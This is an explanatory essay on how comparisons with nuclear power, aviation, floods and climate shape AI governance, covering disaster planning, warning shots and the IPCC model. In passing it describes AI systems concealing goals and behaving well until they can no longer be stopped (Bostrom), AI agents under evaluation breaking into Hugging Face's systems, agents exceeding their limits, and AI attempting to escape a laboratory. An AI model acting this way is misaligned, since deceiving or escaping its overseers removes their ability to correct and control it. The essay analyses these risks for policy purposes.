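# Comparisons with other risks in the management of advanced AI, and their effect on policy

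## How comparisons work in arguments about AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older dangers, such as nuclear weapons, reactors, airliners, medicines, pandemics or electricity. They use these comparisons to recommend what governments and companies should do, so their recommendations vary with the comparison they choose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives two examples. In 2023, leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an oversight body similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, while the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law.

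Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A developer produces one by running a very large computation over text, images and other data. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a chemistry question, so the developer does not decide in advance what people will use it for.

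An advanced AI model can do harm in several ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the model performs badly at something people relied on it to do. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, separately from malicious use, and adds systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. These distinctions matter because a comparison can suit one kind of harm and not another. For example, an engine failure resembles the failure of an unreliable model, but it is a poor comparison for misuse because somebody is trying to cause the damage.

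### Mapping one field onto another

The familiar field in a comparison is called the source domain, and the unfamiliar one, here AI, is the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that a person who draws an analogy carries over relations between things but not their attributes. For example, someone who compares electric current to water in a pipe carries over the relation between pressure and flow, but not the wetness of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the equations for this pair. The pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant (Δp = F × k), and the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the resistance (Δv = i × R). A student who knows that a narrower pipe needs more pressure for the same flow can therefore guess correctly that a wire with more resistance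 needs more voltage for the same current.

When people compare two systems, they also project features from the source onto the target if the target lacks them and they are connected to what the two systems share. Much policy argument works this way, such as the argument that AI should have public accident investigators because aviation does. As Gentner explains in *Analogy* (2025), such inferences are not guaranteed to be true, and a careful reasoner checks whether the mapping is consistent, whether the inference contradicts known facts about the target, and whether it is relevant to the goal.

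The first comparison that comes to mind warrants some distrust because people more readily recall cases that look similar on the surface. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino gave people situations with the same underlying plot as popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to build a persuasive analogy. Seventy per cent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Experts are better at finding matches based only on underlying relationships, but within their own field, and few people are expert in both AI and reactor safety.

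Counting similarities does little to show how strong an analogy is. An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between a source and a target, notes a further feature of the source, and concludes that the target probably has that feature or something like it. A similarity that has no bearing on the further feature does not strengthen the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

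Philosophers therefore sort the features of an analogy into three groups before judging it. The positive analogy consists of the features both domains share, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that may or may not hold in the target. The encyclopedia credits John Maynard Keynes with introducing these terms in 1921. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out the two domains in a two-column table and added conditions for a good argument. Two of them matter most for policy: first, the feature someone wants to transfer must be causally connected, in the source, to the features the two domains share, and second, no essential feature of the source may be among the known differences. For example, scientists had long reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's view they had to give up the analogy once they discovered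 that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

### An airliner and a frontier model

"A frontier model is like an airliner" is a convenient case, because the likeness is good in some places and bad in others.

| An airliner | A frontier model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A few large companies design it and compete to sell it | The same | Matches |
| Every aircraft of a type shares its design flaws | Every copy of the weights shares their flaws | Matches |
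| A failure can hurt people who had no say in the design | The same | Matches |
| It has one job, to carry people and goods between airports | It has no fixed list of uses | Differs |
| Engineers can explain what each part contributes to flight | Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer | Differs |
| Another one requires a factory | Another one requires copying a file | Differs |
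| Behaviour in test flights is a good guide to behaviour in service | Behaviour in tests may or may not be | Unknown |
| Small failures reveal the causes of large ones | Small failures may or may not | Unknown |

Suppose someone argues that an authority should approve every frontier model before release, since authorities certify every type of airliner and flying is very safe. The matching rows support part of this argument. An authority could enforce its rule because it would have only a few companies to supervise, and one approval could cover all copies of a model because they are alike. Whether a pass would mean that the model is safe depends on the other rows. Certification works in aviation largely because engineers can list the ways an aircraft might fail and test for each. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) objects that testing regimes modelled on aviation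 and nuclear power assume that risks can be specified and contained beforehand, an assumption that fits adaptive, general systems badly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly says that opacity leaves "unknown unknowns" in how a model reasons, but it concludes that governments should rely more on audits, incident reports and documented arguments for safety. Opacity lowers the confidence that a passed test deserves, but it is not by itself a reason to give up on testing.

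The same table supports a different inference better. If the proposal is that independent investigators should examine every serious AI failure and publish their findings, it matters less that the model has no fixed list of uses, because the investigators start from a failure that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point, as a criticism of Hesse, that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion a person wants to draw. It is therefore more useful to ask what made a particular rule or institution work in aviation than to ask whether AI "is like" aviation.

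How much the speaker is claiming also matters. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, suggested that they might share a thirteenth, an attraction to pointed metal, and called for an experiment to test this. Such an analogy shows that an idea deserves investigation, which is a much weaker claim than that the idea is true. In debates on AI people easily slip from the weaker claim to the stronger, partly because no equivalent experiment is available.

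### What metaphors do to policy

Comparisons also influence people who never state them as arguments. In *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) reviews research on technology and law and finds that metaphors have an influence at five stages, from the laboratory to the courtroom.

Metaphors first influence what gets invented. Scholars have argued that engineers continued to believe in the electric car in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1, partly because they thought of it as a computer on wheels. Metaphors then influence who studies a technology's effects. For example, the similarity between software code and legal text drew lawyers into the study of code. Metaphors also influence what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has been less effective for the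 campaign against "killer robots".

Once officials start drafting policy, the comparison they use steers them towards some policy tools over others. Those who call AI a product turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. Comparisons reach legislators and judges last. In lawsuits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics reply that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. On that view, training would be lawful or fall outside copyright altogether.

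Most of this evidence is historical interpretation. In the case of the electric car, batteries and fuel prices also mattered, and nobody can test what would have happened without the metaphor. Maas himself cites an experiment in which the wording used to describe crime shifted opinion but did not reverse the majority view. His cases provide firmer evidence that the choice of comparison can have legal consequences. In the copyright suits, for example, each side's comparison implies a different verdict.

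His survey lists 55 comparisons, grouped by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an optimiser, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity) and how it incidentally affects the world (a pollutant, a source of catastrophe). He notes what each comparison brings to policymakers' attention. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to proliferation and rivalry between states, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to industrial growth and who shares in the gains. The list even includes "frontier model", since a frontier suggests danger and opportunity in a place with little law.

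Maas argues that a metaphor is never simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that trouble starts when people forget they had a choice. This seems to happen in practice. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy in American states, found that many state committees' reports relied on inconsistent metaphors where a law would have needed precise definitions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see the same problem in the EU's AI Act and call it an "analogy trap". By their reading, the Act treats AI variously as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary like a social media platform, and each borrowed category brings in duties that fit poorly with the others. They concede, however, that reasoning from established frameworks is a normal way for institutions to learn. They propose treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and businesses,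 which they call the "Digital Gorilla". This is also a metaphor and needs the same scrutiny.

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

The comparison with nuclear technology has the largest literature devoted to it, so it is a good case for examining what scholars learn from a comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and selected 43 works in English that draw on nuclear history to derive lessons for governing AI. She excluded works that mention the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, that make no recommendations, or that only argue for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

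Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four problem areas. The first covers the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. The second covers security and rivalry between states, and the third covers models for international institutions and agreements. The fourth, which is the most recent and in her judgement quite optimistic, covers what the regulation of nuclear power can teach about making AI safe domestically. Over time, the comparisons have shifted from the 1940s towards later treaties and inspection regimes. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant analogy changes faster than researchers can study it.

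Her main finding is that a comparison can be useful in three ways without supplying a template. First, it can supply concepts. Stafford and co-authors, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Second, it can supply warnings. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to lock in American dominance. AI proposals that lock in one country's lead may be rejected too. Third, it can widen the range of political options people consider, by showing that statesmen once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body.

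Many critics argue that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for these comparisons to be useful. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do most of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the three uses of comparison do not require close similarity. A warning can even depend on a difference, such as when a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

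This reply is right within limits, but it supports more of the critics' case than it may seem to. Many of them were attacking proposals to copy an institution, and those proposals do require close similarity. A warning must also meet Hesse's causal condition. The failure of the American plan is evidence about AI only if its cause, a rival's suspicion of being locked out, is also present in AI. The appeal to imagination needs the least similarity and proves the least. The fact that leaders once discussed a bold plan shows that such a plan can be discussed, but not whether it would work. Hatz's review also left out works that make no recommendations, so it mainly covers authors who had already found the comparison useful. This makes it better evidence of how they use the comparison than of how often it helps.

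The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but gives three reasons for using nuclear arms control: the stakes are comparable, no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The first two reasons are claims about the two fields that a reader can test. The third explains why the comparison will appeal to the paper's audience, but is not evidence that the comparison is sound.

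### Six questions to ask of each comparison

Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it leaves out, and what other metaphor could have been used. These questions examine the wording of a comparison, but judging whether a safety practice from another field would work for AI also requires examining the danger it was designed to address. Six questions cover most of what matters for that judgment.

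1. Do people understand the danger in advance? A regulator can write a test only for a failure that someone has already described.

2. Is there a record of failures from which to compute rates? Engineers who have watched thousands of valves wear out can estimate how often the next one will fail. For an event that has never happened they have to fall back on theory and judgement, and a precise figure may then mislead.

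3. How long is the warning time, that is, the interval between the first reliable sign of a danger and the harm? If it is long, a government can afford to wait for the sign before it acts. If it is short, the safeguards have to be in place already.

4. Can anyone contain or reverse the harm? Where the answer is yes, a society can learn by trial and error, at a price. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* likens AI to nuclear technology chiefly because both may involve steps that nobody can take back.

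5. Does the source of harm react to safeguards? Rising water does not change course because engineers have published the plans of a dike. A criminal who wants to misuse a model does look for the gap in its protections, and in a loss of control the AI system might itself work around them. Past failure rates are a poor guide against an opponent who adapts.

6. Can an inspector see and count the dangerous thing? Verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a party keeps an agreement, depends on the answer. Uranium is a physical material that gives off radiation. Computer chips are physical too but, as one of the works in Hatz's review points out, they emit no radiation and are harder to detect, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel at all.

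## Natural disasters and climate change

Governments have planned for floods and storms for longer than for almost any other danger. They have river records that go back generations, forecasters whose predictions anyone can check, and agencies that rehearse their responses. Several writers on AI have borrowed from this field, mainly the practice of preparing for an event without knowing when it will happen.

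### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster managers divide risk into three parts. The hazard is the thing that can do harm, such as a river in flood. Exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the flood would hurt them. A modest flood can kill many people in a town full of basement flats, and so is a greater risk than a large flood in an empty valley, where there is almost no risk. Practitioners often write this as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A government that cannot stop the rain can still reduce the risk by keeping houses off the flood plain or raising those already there.

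Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied this formula to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where work on a model's goals reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and making systems robust reduces vulnerability. The formula also applies outside the laboratory. If a model can find flaws in software that many hospitals use, that ability is the hazard, the number of hospitals running the software is the exposure, and a hospital without backups is more vulnerable than one that can work on paper for a week. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that scholars of human extinction had concentrated on hazards and neglected exposure and vulnerability.

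An average figure for vulnerability gives a fair estimate of flood damage, but it works less well for AI because it understates the harm from an attacker who seeks out hospitals without backups.

American emergency managers have divided their work into four phases since the late 1970s. The table shows these phases for a flood and for a large cyberattack carried out with an AI model.

| Phase | Flood | Cyberattack using an AI model |
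|---|---|---|
| Mitigation: reducing the damage long beforehand | Levees, limits on building near the river | Repairing common software, restricting who can use the model's hacking abilities |
| Preparedness: getting ready to act | Forecasts, evacuation drills | Emergency contacts at developers, rehearsed shutdown plans |
| Response: acting during the event | Evacuation, rescue | Cutting off the attackers' access, isolating infected machines |
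| Recovery: restoring normal life | Rebuilding, insurance payments | Restoring data, compensating victims |

Climate policy uses the word "mitigation" differently from disaster management, which causes confusion in AI debates. In climate policy, mitigation means reducing the hazard itself by cutting emissions, while building a levee counts as "adaptation". The distinction hardly matters to flood managers, who cannot control the weather, but it matters a great deal for AI because companies create the hazard and could create less of it.

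### The hundred-year flood

Engineers use return periods, the average intervals between floods of a given size, to help decide how high to build levees. The US Geological Survey (USGS) measures the country's rivers and publishes estimates of return periods. Its *100 year flood* defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given year, so about 10,000 would occur in a million years. These floods are not evenly spaced, and on one river the gaps between "ten-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years.

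A family with a 30-year mortgage cares about the chance of at least one flood before the loan ends. If the chance of a flood is 1 per cent each year and the years are independent, the chance of no flood in thirty years is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one is therefore about 26 per cent, the figure in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. For a return period of T years and a stay of n years, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

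The choice of 1 per cent was political as well as technical. The US government made it the basis of its flood insurance programme in the 1960s because, according to USGS's *100-Year flood*, it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. No government has adopted a comparable figure for AI, such as a yearly chance of catastrophe that it would tolerate.

Even if a rule limited the probability of an AI disaster, nobody could calculate whether a developer met it. Hydrologists estimate the probability of floods larger than any on record by taking the highest water level of each year, fitting a curve to several decades of these peaks and extending it. They can do this because small and large floods both come from rain falling on the same valley. Even so, the estimates are uncertain. For the hundred-year flood on the Big Piney River, USGS is 90 per cent sure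 that the water would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Christopher Milly and colleagues argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008) that climate change had already undermined this assumption for rivers.

The record for AI is far too short to estimate the return period of a catastrophe. If people had used frontier models widely for four years without one, the yearly probability could still be about 53 per cent, since four years without a catastrophe would then happen one time in twenty, from (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05. A century without a catastrophe would lower that limit to 3 per cent. Even the 53 per cent limit assumes that each year's models are as dangerous as the last, although developers are trying hard to make them more capable. Return periods could work for common AI failures, such as outages or a known kind of fraud, because these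 happen often enough to count.

### When a precaution pays

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to take a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs C whether or not a storm comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. Without the precaution, the average loss is the probability of the storm multiplied by L, so acting is cheaper on average when that probability exceeds C/L. If covering an orchard costs 2 and a frost would destroy fruit worth 100, the farmer should cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 2 per cent. If the covers save only half the fruit, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

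Applied to AI, the rule supports a common argument among people who worry about catastrophe, that a danger need not be likely to justify an expensive safeguard. The farmer can check how often frost followed a forecast of a 2 per cent chance, but nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way, and experts' answers can depend heavily on the wording of a question. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could fully automate all occupations within 121 years. Another group, asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, gave an even chance within 44 years. Part of the gap may come from earlier questions, since the first group had just given dates for a series of single occupations. Either way, forecasts that differ by 77 years are a weak basis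 for judging whether a risk reaches a threshold of 2 per cent.

The loss is also hard to enter into the formula. If it includes human extinction, L becomes so large that C/L is almost zero, and under the rule any precaution with even a slight chance of working is worth taking. That would include both halting AI development, in case AI escapes control, and speeding it up, in case a hostile state develops advanced AI first. A farmer can also expect to recover the cost of needless precautions over many seasons, but a society deciding about an unprecedented technology has no series of repeated decisions over which to break even, so it has to accept the reasoning in advance.

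The rule also assumes that the farmer has to decide now. Often the farmer can wait for a better forecast, which makes sense as long as it will arrive early enough to spread the covers before the frost. Much of the argument about when to act on AI is about whether better evidence about the risks will arrive in time to act on it.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought AGI was so distant that work on its safety could wait until it was clearly approaching.

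Yudkowsky's argument starts from an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put students in a room to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke seep in. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it grew thick enough to make them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that all three would stay silent would have been 0.25³, or under 2 per cent. The samples are small, but the difference is very large, and Yudkowsky reports that the replications he had read found the same effect.

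In his interpretation, people do not want to look frightened of something that may be harmless, so each one glances at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, which philosophers call common knowledge.

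Yudkowsky then argues that AI will provide smoke but no alarm. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's AlphaGo used more general methods to master the board game Go, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too. Leading researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was close if they could see how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or met a machine that impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky points out that all of these would happen at the very end, if at all.

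Yudkowsky supports this with the history of invention. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Someone who does not yet see how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because the timing depends on what the best-informed group knows. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

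These examples are selected, and experts have also erred in the opposite direction. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His error is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, which is that the timing is unpredictable, not that experts always guess too late. The larger difficulty is that "no clear sign will come" does not imply "start now" unless people can already do something useful. Yudkowsky offers a comparison, which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien fleet due in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it. This is persuasive support for thinking and research, which cost little. It is much weaker support for expensive measures, such as halting the development of a technology, whose value depends on getting the date roughly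 right.

Grace (2021), who had led the survey of researchers, replied that this is not how people usually escape danger, even from fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who were with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. All ten people who died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 had been in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She suggests that alarms work, when they do, because they wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give nervous people something to point to other than their own nerves. She also suggests that in schools and dormitories an alarm means that someone in authority wants everybody outside.

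Grace's evidence is looser than the original experiment, consisting of television footage, a month of Twitter posts and her own experience of an Oxford dormitory. But she needs to show only that alarms often fail and that people often act without them, and she has better examples of the second point. Scientists became concerned about the ozone layer gradually. A few biologists worried about the first DNA-splicing experiments, and although others opposed them until the end, the field still met at Asilomar in California to discuss limits. Alarm about Covid rose and fell in waves. Grace could not find a moment in any of these cases when caution suddenly became respectable. She expects concern about AI to develop in the same way, with evidence accumulating, discussion growing and some people risking embarrassment early.

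Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds, and that person could be cautious because no colleagues were watching for signs of fear. A government could likewise decide in advance which AI test results trigger which actions. It would not need to determine whether AGI is near, because the tests could cover narrower questions that are easier to test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

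Events up to 2026 fit Grace's picture of gradual escalation better than paralysis. The heads of leading AI companies have asked for regulation, and in the summer of 2026 some developers paused part of their training. However, Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant near the end with people still disputing them, and people still dispute them. The two accounts therefore differ mainly about whether concern will grow fast enough.

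### Warning shots

Many people who expect no fire alarm still hope for a warning shot, meaning an accident or attack serious enough to change minds but small enough to survive. The two ideas are easy to confuse. A warning shot is evidence of danger, while a fire alarm in this sense signals that AI has reached a certain level of ability. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an undated explainer, gives an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people had agreed beforehand that this would mean AGI was close.

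In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the cyber risks from current AI "warning shots" in an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, the same capabilities and much graver biological and nuclear threats could be present in open models that no government could control. He proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which many people would also count as a warning shot.

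The warning-shot metaphor assumes that someone intends the warning. A ship's crew misses on purpose, and the other crew can infer that a better-aimed shot will follow. Nobody stages AI incidents as warnings, so nothing guarantees that small ones will come before large ones. Small river floods carry information about large ones because the same process causes both, but small and large AI harms may have different causes. A wave of AI-assisted fraud, for example, is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would obey its operators.

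The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with goals its makers would reject might behave well while it was weak, because they would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would act on those goals only once they could no longer stop it. In that case, a long run of good behaviour would not show that the system was safe, and it might be impossible to recover from the first serious failure.

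A common reply is that an AI catastrophe without earlier warning would require a very competent first attempt. Developers train many systems of varying ability, and a less capable one is likely to try and fail before a more capable one succeeds. The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support, since AI agents exceeded their limits in ways that people noticed and survived. But those incidents don't show how many such acts went unnoticed, or whether a more capable system would be as easy to catch. Some warnings are reasonable to expect, but it would be reckless to make safety depend on them.

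A warning is also of little use to a government that does not know how to respond. Axios reports that in June 2026, alarm over Anthropic's model Mythos reached an American administration that had until then preferred to leave AI alone. An export-control order froze the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-vetted partners at first. Officials had acted very quickly on their concern, but they had to improvise the response. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

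### Preparing for an AI emergency

Proposals to fill this gap borrow directly from disaster planning. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues took their approach from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing the form or date of the next attack or outbreak. They looked for gaps in the US federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to a sudden threat from AI in three scenarios: a powerful system becomes capable of escaping human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

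Planners can use scenarios without estimating a disaster's return period. A fire brigade can find out that its ladders are too short for the local hospital without knowing the probability of a fire there. Scenarios can still mislead planners about priorities, because a vivid story feels more probable than it is, and the next emergency may not be one they planned for.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg offered a more general scheme in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to start, spread to a global scale, and then reach everyone. Prevention is meant to stop it from starting, response to stop it from spreading, and resilience to stop it from reaching everyone. If each defence has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Halving any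 one defence's chance of failure halves the result. Strengthening all three is therefore usually sensible, since the first improvements to a neglected defence tend to take little effort. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and an AI system that can defeat its developer's safeguards is more likely to defeat the response team as well.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given degree. They sort measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a water company, these might be a law that deters the attacker, software repairs that defeat the attack, and spare pumps that restore the supply. They recommend that societies repeatedly assess new risks, choose responses and put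 them into practice. They favor adaptation because controlling all developers becomes harder as more of them learn to build a capable model, and because restricting a model also blocks its good uses.

Loss of control is the hardest case to plan for. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recommend that developers and governments agree in advance on warning signs, whom to tell and how to contain a system. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, distinguish degrees of loss of control by how severe and lasting it is, and recommend limiting where developers and users deploy a system, which tools they give it and what they permit it to do. These limits mostly reduce exposure,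 and an organisation can adopt them without first working out what goals, if any, a model has.

The response phase looks much weaker. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, another RAND researcher, examined how governments could respond to a hostile AI system that had already spread across the world's computers. He considered sending other software to hunt it down, shutting off the internet, and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics. He found that these options might well fail and could do enormous damage. Flood managers can rely on rescue when a levee breaks, but if the worst form of loss of control has no workable equivalent, effort is worth far more before the event than after it.

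Governments have started with incident reporting and response procedures. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to federal playbooks for cyber incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Developers must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

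### Who should bear the cost

Emergency planners usually take the hazard as given, and some critics object that applying their methods to AI favours developers, because AI hazards, unlike hurricanes, result from companies' decisions. If a company releases a better hacking tool and a hospital has to buy better defences, the hospital and its patients pay for the company's decision. The same complaint is common in climate policy, where poor countries build sea walls against warming caused mostly by richer countries' emissions.

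The objection is economic as well as moral. Suppose it would cost the public four times as much to protect itself from a danger as it would cost the developer to remove it. If the public pays, people are safe, but society has spent more than it needed to, and the developer has no reason to remove the next danger either. Flood policy has a related problem. The geographer Gilbert White argued from the 1940s onwards that levees could increase flood losses, because people felt safe and built more behind them. Stronger public defences against AI could similarly encourage companies to release more dangerous models, on the grounds that society can now cope.

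Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, and they are right that controls are not enough for some dangers. Once a company has published a model's weights, no order can recall every copy, and a developer abroad may ignore the law. A hospital that refuses on principle to prepare for such cases harms only its patients. The objection to adaptation is much stronger when a model exists only on its developer's own computers, because the developer can reduce the hazard at the source, usually for less than thousands of potential victims would spend to protect themselves.

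The party that carries out a precaution does not have to pay for it. A government could fund public defences with a levy on frontier developers, or make them liable for damage. California's reporting rule already places some of the work on companies, and Hassabis wants the industry to fund his proposed watchdog. None of these measures is a general fund for hospitals or town councils, which are among the least able to defend themselves. Liability is also inadequate for the most extreme harms, because no company could pay for them afterwards. The case for reducing the hazard itself is therefore strongest for those harms.

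### The IPCC as a model

Climate policy has given AI governance both a vocabulary and a model for an institution. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They wanted governments to have an independent account of what AI could do before deciding how to regulate it.

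The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Other experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors use fixed terms for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90.

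Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but it also makes the findings hard for any member government to disown later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half since 1990. Agreement on the science helped governments negotiate but did not make them willing to bear the cost of acting.

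The *International AI Safety Report* follows part of this design. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts help synthesise existing research, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts. Because governments do not negotiate each line, the writers can work faster and more freely, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

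The UN panel has a broader political base. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel is to write one summary report a year, covering only non-military AI, and present it to a new UN meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Leaving out military uses made agreement easier, but some of the most dangerous applications are military.

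Both bodies work much faster than the IPCC. The IPCC's sixth assessment began in 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a world champion, and ended in March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A review of AI on that schedule would have described systems that nobody used any more. Even a yearly report can be out of date by the time it appears. Work on the first full *International AI Safety Report* stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for its model o3 that were far better than earlier results, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, between its full reports. On Hassabis's timeline of 18 months until graver threats arrive, there would be time for one or two more yearly reports.

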